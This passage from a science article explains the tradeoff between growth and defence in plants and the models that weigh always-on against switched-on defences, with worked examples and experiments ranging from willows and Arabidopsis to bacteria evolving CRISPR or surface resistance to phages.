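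The long-fenced willows were also about 120 centimetres taller than unprotected ones, but little of that seems to come from making less of the defensive chemicals. After allowing for fencing and browsing, the researchers estimate that willows were 2.4 centimetres shorter for each extra 10 milligrams of phenolic glycosides per gram of leaf. Fenced and unfenced shrubs differed by about 26 milligrams per gram, which would account for roughly 6 of the 120 centimetres, and most of the rest was presumably eaten by animals.

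### Diverted resources and hormone signals

A defence can slow a plant's growth in two ways. It may use carbon, nitrogen and energy that the plant would otherwise use to build leaves. Or the signal that switches on the defence may also slow growth, even when the plant has enough resources for both.

Ecologists have usually assumed that defence takes materials a plant could have used to grow, but the evidence is mixed. Keck, Siemens and Ziegenbein (2010), in *Optimal defense in plants*, write that experiments had not shown that these allocation costs matter much for resistance to pests. Perkovich and Ward (2021), in *Herbivore-induced defenses are not under phylogenetic constraints in the genus Quercus (oak)*, grew saplings of 12 oak species and clipped some of them to imitate browsing. They found tradeoffs between growth and defence among the unclipped trees, but seldom among the clipped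 ones. If a shortage of materials caused the tradeoff, we would expect it to be at least as clear in the clipped trees, which also had tissue to replace.

The second explanation is based on jasmonate, the wound hormone that turns on a plant's defence genes. Jasmonate also slows growth. The more of it plant biologists apply, the less a seedling's roots lengthen, and they use this effect as a routine test. According to *Control of Carbon Assimilation and Partitioning by Jasmonate*, researchers mostly studied the hormone's effects on defence and growth separately until they began to ask whether one signal produces the tradeoff between them.

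Campos, Yoshida and colleagues (2016), in *Rewiring of jasmonate and phytochrome B signalling uncouples plant growth-defense tradeoffs*, tested the cost of defence in *Arabidopsis*. In an undisturbed plant, a family of proteins called JAZ repressors keeps the defence genes off. Jasmonate causes the plant to destroy these repressors, which turns the defence genes on. The researchers disabled five of the 13 JAZ genes, in effect turning an inducible defence into a constitutive one. The resulting plants, named *jazQ*, made more defensive chemicals than ordinary plants, even without being attacked, and resisted caterpillars much better. They also had smaller leaves and shorter roots.

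Next they treated *jazQ* with a chemical that causes random mutations and searched the descendants for plants that had regained their size but kept the purple pigment that accompanies an active defence. One such plant had lost phytochrome B, a light receptor. In full light, phytochrome B holds back a group of proteins that promote growth. In the shade of other plants it becomes less active, so the plant stretches towards the light.

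To rule out the effects of other mutations, the researchers recreated the combination by crossing *jazQ* with a known phytochrome B mutant. The combined mutants had larger leaf rosettes than either parent and were as resistant to caterpillars as *jazQ*. Their resistance was surprising, because losing phytochrome B alone makes a plant highly susceptible to the same caterpillar.

The combined mutants had thinner, flatter leaves on longer stalks, which caught more light for the amount of material in them. The whole plant photosynthesised at about the normal rate, so the extra growth did not come from more efficient photosynthesis. Campos and colleagues conclude that a hormone network restricts growth when jasmonate signalling is active, and that diverted resources are probably not the cause here, though they add that both explanations can be true.

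If they are right, part of the growth that a plant seems to lose through defence depends on how the plant is regulated, which evolution or a plant breeder could change. The effect may not be limited to one mutant. *Decoupling of Plant Growth and Accumulation of Biologically Active Compounds* reports that St John's wort plants accumulated defensive compounds without the usual loss of growth when they received methyl jasmonate together with far-red light, which imitates shade.

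Defence may still have a cost in this mutant, though. Its larger leaves are thinner, and its roots are as sensitive to jasmonate as those of *jazQ*, so the uncoupling applies to the leaves but not the roots. The mutant has also lost a receptor that ordinary plants use to sense their neighbours, which may matter more in a crowded field than in a growth chamber. Campos and colleagues suggest that the brake on growth, which ordinary plants have kept, may help them prepare for further attacks or survive several stresses at once.

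*Jasmonate Signaling Pathway Modulates Plant Defense, Growth, and Their Trade-Offs* reports that losing phytochrome B completely repaired *jazQ*'s reproductive defects as well as its growth, which suggests that the combined mutants don't simply keep more leaf by making fewer seeds. But Campos and colleagues leave open whether slower growth benefits an ordinary plant. To settle this, researchers would need to count the seeds of both kinds of plant with and without insects, as Zavala and Baldwin did for tobacco, and preferably outdoors.

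### Where a plant should put its defences

McKey and Rhoades developed optimal defence theory in the 1970s to explain why the concentration of poisons varies so much within a single plant. The theory requires only that defence has a cost, whatever the source. It predicts that plants will put more defence into parts that are more valuable, more at risk or less costly to defend.

An example with invented numbers shows how the three combine. Suppose each dose of defence costs the plant *c* = 0.5 seeds and halves the remaining expected loss. If losing a part costs *V* seeds and the chance of an attack is *p*, the expected loss without defence is *pV*. With *n* doses, the total expected cost is *pV*/2ⁿ + *cn*. The plant should add doses as long as the next one saves more seeds than it costs.

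| Part | Seeds lost if eaten (*V*) | Chance of attack (*p*) | Expected loss (*pV*) | Seeds saved by each successive dose | Doses worth making |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Young leaf | 10 | 60% | 6 | 3, 1.5, 0.75, 0.38 | 3 |
| Old leaf | 3 | 20% | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Pod of 20 seeds | 20 | 50% | 10 | 5, 2.5, 1.25, 0.63, 0.31 | 4 |

The pod gets the most defence and the old leaf none, but ranking parts by value alone can give the wrong order. If each dose in the pod cost two seeds rather than half a seed, only the first two would be worth making, and the pod would have less defence than the young leaf despite being worth twice as much.

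McCall and Fordyce (2010), in *Can optimal defense theory be used to predict the distribution*, tested optimal defence theory with a meta-analysis of published and unpublished studies. Young leaves had higher concentrations of defensive chemicals than old ones, as the theory predicts. The difference was just as large when the young leaves had already expanded, which suggests that it isn't simply due to leaves diluting their chemicals as they grow. Flowers had no more defence than leaves. The researchers suggest that flowers have to attract insects as well as repel them, so poison in a flower may reduce pollination.

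McCall and Fordyce assumed that young leaves and flowers are more valuable. Keith and Mitchell-Olds (2017), in *Testing the optimal defense hypothesis in nature*, measured value directly in *Boechera stricta*, a wild relative of *Arabidopsis* that mostly pollinates itself. At three sites in Idaho, they removed a third of the lower leaves, a third of the stem leaves, or a third of the flowers and young fruits, and left other plants intact. They later found 722 of the 900 plants. Removing leaves had no detectable effect on the number of fruits, while removing flowers and fruits reduced it by 30%. The plant defends itself with mustard-like chemicals called glucosinolates. In a separate experiment with transplanted *Boechera*, their concentration was more than three times as high in the fruits as in the stem leaves.

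The clipping result was not guaranteed, because some plants make up for lost flowers by producing more, though these did not. The researchers also report that natural insect damage to fruits reduced fitness more than damage to leaves. This is weaker evidence, because they measured fitness as the number of fruits minus the share that insects had eaten, so damage to fruits lowered it automatically.

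Insects also ate more of the fruits (7.2%) than of the stem leaves (5.6%), so the fruits' value to the plant and their risk of attack both predict that they will be better defended. The researchers can't tell from this study which matters more. They also found no effect of glucosinolate concentration on how much the insects ate, but they may have had too few plants to detect one.

Other tests mostly agree with the theory. It holds broadly for glucosinolates in roots, according to iDiv's *MIE Group News* (2017). *Impact of the female and hermaphrodite forms of Opuntia robusta* found that one of two defensive compounds in a prickly pear was more common in younger pads, as predicted, while the other showed a less consistent pattern. Nearly all these tests measure chemicals, but a part with little poison may have tough tissue or spines instead, and *Plant traits that predict resistance to herbivores*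 (2011) questions whether chemicals are plants' most important defence.

The theory is also hard to disprove. Keith and Mitchell-Olds note that in its broadest form it is only the claim that plants allocate defences in whatever way is adaptive. If researchers don't measure value, risk and cost independently, they can explain almost any result afterwards by supposing that one of the three was different. For example, they can suppose that an undefended flower was less valuable than it seemed or more costly to defend.

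Risk also changes with time, so the theory can predict when defences should be always on and when they should be switched on. In the example, the old leaf isn't worth defending while its chance of attack is 20%. Once a caterpillar starts to eat it, the chance is 100%, the expected loss rises to three seeds, and two doses become worth making if they can take effect in time. *A comparison of inducible, ontogenetic, and interspecific sources of variation* makes the corresponding prediction for real leaves. Young leaves are soft and herbivores often attack them, so their chemical defences should always be on. Toughness protects mature leaves, so their chemical defences can stay off until a herbivore attacks.

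Wild tobacco does nearly the opposite with its inhibitors. Before attack, Zavala and Baldwin's unaltered plants had more inhibitor in the old leaves at the base than in the younger leaves on the stem. After 11 days of feeding, the level rose two-and-a-half times in the stem leaves but by only about a tenth in the old ones. Black mustard also responds most strongly in its young leaves, according to *Leaf metabolic signatures induced by real and simulated herbivory in black mustard*. These results don't rule out the prediction, because young leaves can have other chemicals that are always present. Young tobacco leaves, for example, are rich in nicotine, though the hornworm can detoxify it.

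## When is it cheaper to keep a defence on than to switch it on?

A plant can safely leave an old leaf undefended until a caterpillar bites it only if the defence then takes effect quickly enough. A comparison of always-on and switched-on defences therefore has to count both the cost of the defence itself and the damage an attacker does before a switched-on defence takes effect.

### The break-even attack probability

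Suppose an always-on defence costs an organism 10 units of fitness in every period, such as a season, whether or not anything attacks. A switched-on defence costs 1 unit for standby, which pays for the detector and whatever else the organism has to keep ready. If an attack comes, the response costs another 20 units, and the attacker does 30 units of damage before the response works. If the probability of an attack in any period is *p*, the switched-on defence costs 1 + 50*p* on average. The two defences cost the same when

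10 = 1 + 50*p*, so *p* = 9/50 = 18%.

This is the break-even attack probability. In general it is

*p** = (*A* − *S*) / (*U* + *D*),

where *A* is the cost of the always-on defence, *S* the cost of standby, *U* the usage cost of the response and *D* the damage during the delay. Below *p** the switched-on defence is cheaper, and above it the always-on one is.

If the damage during the delay doubles to 60, the break-even probability falls to about 11%. If the damage stays at 30 but the always-on defence costs 20 instead of 10, the break-even probability rises to 38%. An always-on defence that costs more than 51 is never worth having, because the total cost with the switched-on defence is only 51 even when an attack is certain.

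The formula's numerator is the difference between two standing costs, the costs researchers know least about. If the true cost of the always-on defence were 4, the break-even probability would be 6%, and an organism attacked in one season out of ten would do better to keep the defence always on. At a cost of 10, the same organism would do better to switch it on when needed.

The calculation assumes that every attack triggers the response and nothing else does. Real detectors miss some attacks and respond to false alarms, which changes how readily a defence should switch on. The calculation also assumes that there is at most one attack per period and that either defence protects completely once it is on. Few defences do, as the attacked tobacco plants in Zavala and Baldwin's experiment showed.

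A third option is to have no defence. If an undefended organism loses 100 units in an attack, its average loss is 100*p*, which is less than the 1 + 50*p* for a switched-on defence when *p* is below 2%. In this example, the cheapest option is no defence when *p* is below 2%, a switched-on defence between 2% and 18%, and an always-on defence above 18%.

### An attacker that multiplies

A fixed figure for the damage hides the reason why delay matters so much. An attacker that doubles every 12 hours is four times as numerous after one day and 16 times after two. Shudo and Iwasa (2001), in *Inducible defense against pathogens and parasites*, modelled an attacker that multiplies inside the host, and allowed the host to have any amount of each defence. They set out the equations in a Japanese summary, *生体防御* ("Host defence"):

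d*N*/d*t* = (*r* − *e*₀*z*)*N* until time *L*

d*N*/d*t* = (*r* − *e*₀*z* − *e*₁*x*)*N* after time *L*

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| *N* | Number of attackers in the host, starting at *N*₀ |
| *r* | Rate at which the attackers multiply if nothing opposes them |
| *z*, *x* | Amount of always-on defence and of switched-on defence |
| *e*₀, *e*₁ | How far one unit of each defence lowers the attackers' growth rate |
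| *c*₀, *c*₁ | Cost of one unit of each defence |
| *L* | Induction delay |
| *p* | Probability of an attack |
| *K* | Damage that one attacker does per unit of time |

The best defence is the one that minimises the expected total loss,

*c*₀*z* + *p*·*c*₁*x* + *p*·*K*∫*N* d*t*.

The term *c*₀*z* has no *p* because the host bears it whether or not an attack comes. The integral adds up the attackers over time, so ten attackers for three days do as much damage as thirty for one day. The two defences together must lower the attackers' growth rate below zero, or the attackers would never disappear and the damage would have no limit.

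Shudo and Iwasa proved that there is always a single best combination of defences and no other local optimum. To find out when a host should have only one kind of defence, it is therefore enough to check whether adding a little of the other would help.

Take a host with only always-on defence. Its attackers decline from the start at the rate *d* = *e*₀*z* − *r*, and the integral comes to *N*₀/*d*. More defence makes the attackers disappear sooner but costs more. The total loss is smallest when *d* = √(*pKN*₀/*q*₀), where *q*₀ = *c*₀/*e*₀ is the price of lowering the attackers' growth rate by one unit with always-on defence. Let *q*₁ = *c*₁/*e*₁ be the corresponding price for switched-on defence. Adding some switched-on defence is not worthwhile if

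*q*₀ < *p*·*q*₁·e^(*dL*).

With no delay, this condition reduces to *q*₀ < *p*·*q*₁. The always-on defence must then cost less than *p* times as much as the switched-on one, because the host bears the always-on cost all the time and the switched-on cost only during an attack. With a delay, the factor e^(*dL*) relaxes this condition. By the time the switched-on defence works, the always-on defence has already cut the attackers to a fraction e^(−*dL*) of their starting number, so the switched-on defence has little left to do.

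Now take a host with only switched-on defence. During the delay nothing opposes the attackers, and they multiply by e^(*rL*). Adding a little always-on defence is not worthwhile if

*q*₀ > *p*·[*q*₁ + *KN*₀∫₀ᴸ *t*e^(*rt*) d*t* + *L*√(*KN*₀*q*₁e^(*rL*))].

Everything after *q*₁ in the brackets comes from the delay. Between the two conditions, the host does best with some of each defence.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the two defences cost the same (*q*₀ = *q*₁ = 10) and the delay is two days. Ten attackers enter the host, each does one unit of damage a day, and their growth rate is 1 per day.

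| Case | Switched-on defence alone is best if *p* is below | Always-on defence alone is best if *p* is above |
|---|---|---|
| As described | 7% | 32% |
| Twice as many attackers at the start, or each twice as harmful | 4% | 25% |
| Half the growth rate | 12% | 32% |
| Half the delay | 27% | 49% |
| No delay | 100% | Never |

If a defence can be switched on without delay and costs the same as one that is always on, there is no reason to keep it on unless an attack is certain. With a two-day delay, some always-on defence is worth having when the chance of attack is only 7%. Increasing either the starting number or the severity raises the loss from waiting, and the two have the same effect because the conditions depend only on their product.

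Shudo and Iwasa report that a higher attack probability, growth rate, starting number, severity or delay widens the range of conditions under which always-on defence alone is best, and narrows the range under which switched-on defence alone is best. The conditions above agree, except that in them the growth rate affects only the point at which a host starts to need some always-on defence. A host that relies on always-on defence needs more of it against a faster-growing attacker, but the attack probability at which it can do without switched-on defence stays the same.

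Having both defences is best over a wide range in every row with a delay. This fits the mealworm beetle, whose always-on defences clear most bacteria before its antimicrobial peptides appear. The model gives no special reason to expect an organism to rely on only one kind of defence.

The model simplifies by assuming that attackers cannot kill the host outright, that the host always meets the same starting number of them, and that each unit of defence costs as much as the last. If damage rose steeply once attackers passed some number, as it would if they could kill the host, a long delay would be worse than the table shows.

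### Fast and slow responses

Shudo and Iwasa also applied their model to organisms with several defences that switch on after different delays. They found that the organism should rely more on the quicker response when the attacker grows fast, when many attackers enter at once, or when the slower response takes much longer to start. A slow but efficient response is better against a small invasion.

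They compared this result with an observation in mice. A small dose of *Leishmania major*, a single-celled parasite that lives inside cells, strengthens the branch of immunity that attacks infected cells, but a large dose does not. If mice switch between branches for the same reason as in the model, the branch that attacks infected cells should take longer to start than the one that makes antibodies. The dose effect alone doesn't confirm this, but researchers could test it by measuring how quickly each branch responds.

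An organism can shorten the delay by making defensive proteins in advance and storing them. Stored proteins may go to waste, however, because the organism has little information before an infection about what it will need (Shudo 2005, *Which strategy the organism's defense system should adopt?*). Insects' store of inactive phenoloxidase is an example of this compromise between speed and waste.

Growth can lengthen the delay, because a developing larva may at times put its resources into growth and be unable to respond. *Dynamic patterns of parasitism and immunity across host development influence optimal strategies* models this interference and finds that it generally raises the best level of always-on immunity, though the result depends on the stage at which the larva first becomes infected.

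### High costs, reliable cues and sharp thresholds

*The evolution of inducible defence* (Harvell, 1990), which predates these models, reviewed defences in animals from sponges to vertebrates. It listed four conditions that favour switching a defence on only when needed: attacks are intermittent and unpredictable, the organism has reliable cues that an attack is under way, defence is costly, and hiding the defence slows parasites' adaptation to it. The last condition is absent from models where the attacker never changes.

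The other conditions correspond to parts of the break-even formula. Intermittent attacks mean a low *p*, and the assumption of perfect detection requires reliable cues. Unpredictability matters because an organism that meets the same attacker every spring could switch its defence on beforehand and avoid the delay.

The effect of high cost depends on which costs are high. If only the usage cost rises, the break-even probability falls, which favours always-on defence. In the base example, raising the usage cost from 20 to 40 lowers the break-even from 18% to 13%. But if every cost of defence doubles and the damage during the delay stays at 30, the break-even rises to 26%. Harvell's condition therefore holds when the standing cost of an always-on defence is high, or when all the costs of defence rise together.

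Later models gave similar results. Tiffin (2006) lists several, starting with Clark and Harvell's from 1992, and reports that they favour switching defences on only when needed if defence is costly or attack is unlikely. Clark and Harvell's model also included the organism's size and reproductive state. For example, an organism with little time left to reproduce has less future growth to protect. According to *Constitutive activation of cellular immunity underlies the evolution of resistance to infection*, the key quantity in such models is how often hosts meet parasites, and experimenters can test the models by varying it.

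Frank (1993), in *A Model of Inducible Defense*, asked how strongly a host should respond as parasites become more common. In his model, a response lowers the host's birth rate and raises its death rate, but reduces the harm from each parasite attack. He found that the best response is all or nothing. The host should stay undefended until the density of parasites passes

(*vα* + *dδ*)(1 − *h*) / (*mγ*)

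and then respond at full strength. Here *v* and *d* are the host's birth and death rates, *α* and *δ* the proportions by which a full response lowers the first and raises the second, *m* the harm per attack and *γ* the share of that harm that the response prevents. The density of hosts, *h*, is a fraction of the largest population that the environment can support.

The parasite density at which hosts should respond falls as the host population becomes more crowded. With the values in Frank's example, this threshold is about 1.1 on the model's scale when the host population is at half its maximum density, and about 0.44 when it is at 80%. Few new offspring can survive in a crowded population, so a host loses little by giving up some reproduction, and surviving an attack matters more.

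The sharp switch follows from Frank's assumption that costs and benefits both rise in a straight line with the strength of the response. If one more unit of response is worthwhile, so is the next, up to the maximum. Frank notes that curved relationships could produce a graded response, and some organisms respond gradually. His model also assumes no delay in switching on the defence. He suggests, citing Clark and Harvell, that a delay may lower the threshold, because a defence that takes time to build matches the attack less closely.

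### Why variable parasites favour a mixture

In the models discussed so far, the advantage of a defence that switches on only when needed is that it avoids costs between attacks. In *Two arms are better than one*, Hamilton, Siva-Jothy and Boots (2008) found another advantage. They modelled an infection inside an insect with both always-on and switched-on defences, without assuming that one kind costs more than the other. When parasites varied in how fast they grew, the best strategy was to combine the two.

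An example shows why variation could have this effect. Suppose half of all infections need 2 units of defence and half need 10, and a unit costs the same whether it is always on or switched on. Even if infection is certain, a host that relies only on always-on defence needs 10 units, and wastes 8 of them whenever the infection is mild. A host with 2 always-on units and 8 in reserve uses 6 on average. A host with only switched-on defence also uses 6 on average, but it responds late to every infection, including the mild ones that 2 always-on units would stop at once.

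In this example the switched-on defence saves resources by matching the response to the parasite, so the host must detect how serious an infection is as well as whether there is one. If all infections needed the same 10 units, switching on would have no such benefit. Real hosts meet many kinds of parasite, and Hamilton and colleagues think this variation is enough to explain why insects and vertebrates use both kinds of defence. Variation may not be the only reason, since the delay in Shudo and Iwasa's model favours a mixture even when every attack is the same.

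### How often a pathogen appears and how long it stays

Mayer, Mora and colleagues (2016), in *Diversity of immune strategies explained by adaptation to pathogen statistics*, found that the best defence can depend on how attacks are spread over time, even when their overall probability is the same. For example, a pathogen with a 25% attack probability may appear at random in one generation out of four, or it may stay for many generations and then disappear for three times as long.

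In their model, a pathogen that is absent in one generation appears in the next with probability *α*, and one that is present disappears with probability *β*. (These are not the quantities that Frank's symbols denote.) Its frequency, the share of generations in which it is present, is

*π* = *α*/(*α* + *β*).

Its characteristic time, which measures how slowly conditions change, is

*τ* = −1/ln(1 − *α* − *β*).

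If *α* is 5% and *β* is 15%, the frequency is 25% and the characteristic time is about 4.5 generations. If *α* is 20% and *β* is 60%, the frequency is still 25%, but the characteristic time is only about 0.6 generations. In the first case, whether the pathogen is present in this generation is a good guide to whether it will be present in the next.

In the model, a cost of c multiplies the number of offspring by e^(−c), so a cost of 1 multiplies it by 0.37. In the main example, an unprotected organism has a cost of 3 when the pathogen is present, which leaves it with 5% of its usual offspring. A fully always-on defence has a cost of 1 in every generation. A defence with no standing investment has a cost of 1.8 when the pathogen is present and 0 when it is absent. Intermediate defences are also possible, and the first small standing investment lowers the cost of an infection more than later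 increases of the same size.

When conditions change quickly, the whole population should inherit protection, and the average cost per generation is

*π*·*c*(defence) + (1 − *π*)·*c*(standing).

If only the two extreme defences existed, they would do equally well when 1.8*π* = 1, at a pathogen frequency of 56%. If intermediate defences are also possible, the best organism keeps its defence off until it is infected when the pathogen's frequency is below about 38%, and keeps it fully on above about 71%. Between those frequencies, it keeps the defence partly on and strengthens it during an infection.

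These percentages are not estimates for any real organism. An always-on defence that reduces an organism's offspring by 63% does far more harm than the tobacco inhibitor, which reduced the number of seed capsules by 25–29%. However, shrinking both costs of protection in the same proportion would not change the 38% and 71%, because they depend only on how much usage cost a host saves for each extra unit of standing cost. An experimenter would have to measure that saving by comparing the same defence at several levels of standing investment.

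Simple averages can mislead here because the break-even formula adds up costs, while a lineage grows by multiplication, so one disastrous generation can undo many good ones. Suppose the pathogen is present in 40% of generations at random, and the only defence available is the always-on one, which has a cost of 1. If every member has the defence, the lineage leaves 0.37 times as many offspring per generation as one with no costs from defence or infection. If no member has it, the lineage matches that cost-free one in clean generations but leaves only 5% as many offspring in the others, which gives a long-run factor of 0.30 per generation. If half the offspring have it, the factor is 0.43, better than either.

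Biologists call this bet-hedging. It requires members of the same lineage to differ in their always-on defence. For these costs and an unpredictable pathogen, it is the best strategy when the pathogen's frequency is between about 9% and 67%. In *Transitions in optimal adaptive strategies for populations in fluctuating environments* (2017), Mayer and the same colleagues show that a "generalist" type, which does fairly well with or without the pathogen, can replace the mixture when the pathogen is present about half the time.

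When a pathogen persists, a population can also adjust through inheritance. If offspring usually inherit protection but sometimes gain or lose it, protected lineages take over while the pathogen is present and unprotected ones recover after it goes. Mayer and colleagues find that offspring should gain or lose protection at random if the pathogen is common. If it is rare, they should gain protection only after their parents have encountered it, because protection gained at random would usually be a burden.

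| How common the pathogen is | Conditions change within about a generation | The pathogen persists for many generations |
|---|---|---|
| Rare | Keep a few defensive cells and multiply them after infection, as vertebrates do with T cells | Acquire protection on meeting the pathogen and pass it on, as bacteria do with CRISPR |
| Intermediate | Keep the defence partly on and strengthen it, as plants do when a local infection raises protection throughout the plant | Combine CRISPR with random gain and loss of protection |
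| Common | Keep a full defence always on, as in the detection of lipopolysaccharide by innate immunity | Gain and lose an always-on defence at random, as when bacteria mutate the surface structures that phages attach to |

The boundaries in the table depend on the costs and are not exactly horizontal or vertical. Still, the pattern fits a broad difference between bacteria and vertebrates. Bacteria reproduce so fast that a phage can persist for many of their generations, whereas a particular strain of virus is unlikely to last one generation of a long-lived vertebrate. The nematode worm *Caenorhabditis elegans*, which has a generation of about four days, can pass on an antiviral response to its offspring, which is consistent with the model's prediction for short-lived animals.

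This agreement is encouraging but not a strict test, because Mayer and colleagues knew which immune systems exist when they built the model, and they named the regions after those systems. When they varied the costs, they found the same regions with shifted boundaries. In simulations, the pattern held in populations as small as 1,000 but blurred in smaller ones.

The model includes the induction delay only indirectly, as part of the cost of defence during an infection. It also counts only the extra cost of defending against one more pathogen. An immune system that can make a new antibody for almost anything takes a lot of resources to build, but once an animal has it, defending against each additional pathogen adds almost nothing to the standing cost. Such a defence may therefore be worth keeping if it protects against thousands of pathogens, even when its cost seems too high for one rare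 pathogen alone.

### When defence changes the risk of attack

Every calculation so far treats the probability of attack as fixed. For an infectious disease, it depends on how many other hosts are infected, and so on how well they defend themselves. In the base example, a host facing a 25% risk should keep its defence on. But if most of its neighbours do the same and infection becomes rare, the risk may fall below 18%, and it becomes cheaper to switch the defence on only when attacked.

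Boots and Best built this feedback into a model in which every host is either susceptible or infected. A susceptible host catches the disease at a rate *βI*, where *I* is the density of infected hosts and *β* the rate of transmission. Infected hosts recover at rate *γ* and die at rate *b* + *α*, where *b* is the ordinary death rate and *α* the extra deaths from infection. The number of infected hosts changes at the rate

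d*I*/d*t* = *βSI* − (*b* + *α* + *γ*)*I*,

where *S* is the density of susceptible hosts.

In this model, always-on defence lowers *β* but also lowers the birth rate of every host. Switched-on defence raises *γ* but also raises the death rate of infected hosts, because the immune response harms them. Switched-on defence shortens the infectious period, but a host that relies on it can still infect others until it recovers, whereas a host that resists infection never passes the disease on.

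Boots and Best worked out where evolution would lead by letting the population settle, introducing a rare mutant with slightly more or less of one defence, and calculating whether it would spread. They repeated this until no mutant could spread. The resulting level of defence is the one that persists once hosts have changed how common the disease is, and it may not be the level that would make the population as a whole healthiest.

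More lethal parasites led to more of both defences, even though the switched-on kind does further harm to an infected host. An example with a single host shows why. Suppose a response doubles the recovery rate from 1 to 2 and adds 0.5 to the death rate. If the death rate during infection was 0.2, the chance of recovering before dying falls from 83% to 74%. If it was 4, the chance rises from 20% to 31%. The response helps when it raises the recovery rate by a larger factor than the death rate, and the same added harm raises the death rate by a smaller factor when that rate is already high.

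Boots and Best also attribute their result to the feedback through prevalence. They conclude that some of the damage in very lethal diseases may come from immune responses that the disease has favoured. Severe inflammation in a dying animal therefore doesn't prove that its immune system is badly adapted. It doesn't prove that the immune system is well adapted either, because the model assumes that the responses evolved under the same disease.

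The ratio between the two defences stayed fairly constant as this kind of parasite became more lethal. It changed more with the host's lifespan, and the direction of the change depended on the parasite. If infected hosts could still reproduce, longer-lived hosts had less of both defences, but always-on defence fell faster. If the parasite sterilised its host, longer-lived hosts had relatively more always-on defence, according to the article's text, though one of its figure captions gives the opposite result. A longer life, which brings more chances of meeting a parasite, therefore doesn't always favour keeping defences on.

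Hosts that live at high density also had relatively more always-on defence against sterilising parasites. This resembles the older idea that plants should have permanent defences if herbivores find them easily. Boots and Best explain the similarity by noting that a herbivore or predator that kills its victim also ends the victim's reproduction, as a sterilising parasite does.

Many of these results would hold even if switched-on defences cost nothing to use. Boots and Best regard the infection that a host suffers before its defence works as the fundamental cost of waiting. This cost is *D* in the break-even formula, and it remains even when *U* is zero.

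The model has no seasons and only one strain of parasite, and its two defences are equally specific. Work by Hamilton and colleagues suggests that variable parasites would make a mixture of the two defences more attractive, and work by Mayer and colleagues suggests that the timing of outbreaks would matter. The parasite also cannot evolve. When Best, Guth and Boots (2025) let it evolve in *The coevolution of parasite virulence and host investment*, long-lived hosts came to rely more on switched-on defence than on always-on defence, unlike in the earlier model.

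## Do organisms that are attacked more often evolve always-on defences?

Most of the models predict that frequent attack favours always-on defence. To test this, researchers need an organism that can evolve either kind of defence during an experiment. The bacterium *Pseudomonas aeruginosa* can do so in days, and much of the evidence comes from this species and one phage, DMS3vir.

### Few phages or many

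Westra and colleagues (2015), in *Parasite Exposure Drives Selective Evolution of Constitutive versus Inducible Defense*, exposed the bacterium *Pseudomonas aeruginosa* to phages and recorded which defence evolved. The bacterium can resist the phage DMS3vir by altering its pilus, which lowers its fitness whether or not it is infected, or by using CRISPR, which lowers its fitness only when it is infected.

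In *Bacterial biodiversity drives the evolution of CRISPR-based phage resistance*, Alseth, Pursey and colleagues report that bacteria mostly evolved the surface change in a nutrient-rich medium, while the same strain relied on CRISPR in a poor medium. They attribute the difference to the higher density of phages in the rich medium. A 2015 University of Exeter press release about the work, *Nature's inbuilt immune defense could protect industrial bacteria from viruses*, likewise reports that bacteria exposed to many phages evolved the permanent surface change, while those exposed to few evolved CRISPR immunity.

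The model by Watson and colleagues shows why the number of phages should matter. CRISPR costs a cell *τaV*, where *aV* is the rate at which phages reach it. This equals the fixed cost *c* of the surface change at a break-even phage density of

*V** = *c*/(*τa*).

As an invented example, suppose *c* is 0.1, so the mutant grows about 10% more slowly than an undefended cell. If *τ* is 0.02 hours, the break-even point is five phages per cell per hour. The CRISPR cell grows faster below that rate, and the mutant grows faster above it. Unlike the break-even attack probability, which cannot exceed one, this threshold can be far above one, because a bacterium may meet many phages and each one further slows the CRISPR cell's growth.

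Alseth and colleagues tested this directly by growing CRISPR-immune bacteria and surface mutants together at several phage doses. Without phages, the CRISPR bacteria had a small advantage, which disappeared as the dose rose. Both defences were present from the start and only the number of phages varied, so this tests the costs more cleanly than the nutrient experiment does.

*Phage gene expression and host responses lead to infection-dependent costs of CRISPR* (Meaden, Capria and colleagues, 2020) provides better evidence that surface mutants would go on to win, which the loss of an advantage doesn't show by itself. The researchers kept six bacterial populations for 30 days and added ten million phages to each every day. CRISPR immunity spread first, but surface mutants then invaded and kept increasing. Every population received the same dose, so the experiment can't show what would have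 happened with fewer phages.

Meaden and colleagues also investigated why infection harms CRISPR cells. They found that the phage's genes become active before CRISPR destroys them, and that this can harm the cell. They consider this the simplest explanation, though a later abstract on a University of Exeter publications page still describes the exact cause of the harm as unknown. They also tested two other explanations. They estimated that only 0.0068% of cells acquired spacers from their own DNA by mistake, which would lead the cells to attack themselves, and they found that infection did not make cells produce more of the CRISPR proteins.

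If this is right, much of what biologists call the cost of using CRISPR is damage that the phage does during the induction delay, so it would belong in *D* rather than *U* in the break-even formula. The prediction stays the same, because both terms count only when an attack comes, but a faster CRISPR response would reduce this damage.

### Immigrants that feed the phages

Resistance usually reduces the number of phages, because they run out of cells to multiply in. CRISPR-immune bacteria also destroy the phages that enter them. As resistance spreads, the risk of infection falls, so relying on CRISPR lowers the bacteria's fitness less.

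In *Immigration of susceptible hosts triggers the evolution of alternative parasite defence strategies*, Chabas, van Houte and colleagues (2016) interrupted this feedback by adding susceptible bacteria to populations that were evolving alongside the phage. At high levels of immigration, the resident bacteria switched from CRISPR to surface changes. Chabas and colleagues attribute the switch to a higher rate of infection, because the phage could multiply in the added bacteria.

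This strengthens the first result, because the infection rate rose without a richer medium. It also means that a population's defence can depend on how many of its neighbours are undefended, as in Boots and Best's model. The infection rate is the more likely cause, but immigration brings in new bacteria as well as new phages, and some of those bacteria could mutate and become resistant.

### Which defence arises first

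The cost comparison assumes that a population already contains both defences, but a susceptible population has to acquire them first. Surface mutations are copying errors, so more of them appear when the bacteria divide more often. A cell can acquire a new spacer only when a phage infects it.

Watson and colleagues found that whichever defence becomes common first weakens selection for the other. Once most cells are resistant, the phages decline, so a new form of resistance brings little benefit. A cell with both defences is hardly better protected than a cell with one, and the surface change still reduces its fitness by a fixed amount.

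They tested whether the number of cell divisions matters by starting cultures with different amounts of susceptible bacteria and the same concentration of phages. The starting bacteria made up between 0.01% and 10% of the final volume. All the cultures grew to similar final densities, which would take roughly 13 doublings from the smallest starting amount and three from the largest. After one day, 77% of the bacteria in the cultures that started with the fewest bacteria had surface resistance, while 51% of those in the cultures that started with the most had CRISPR immunity.

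The larger starting populations were more likely to contain some surface mutants already, which should have worked against this result. The number of divisions therefore seems to have a strong effect of its own. This makes the experiment by Westra and colleagues harder to interpret, because bacteria in a rich medium both divide more and meet more phages. Some of the surface resistance in that experiment may have come from a larger supply of mutants.

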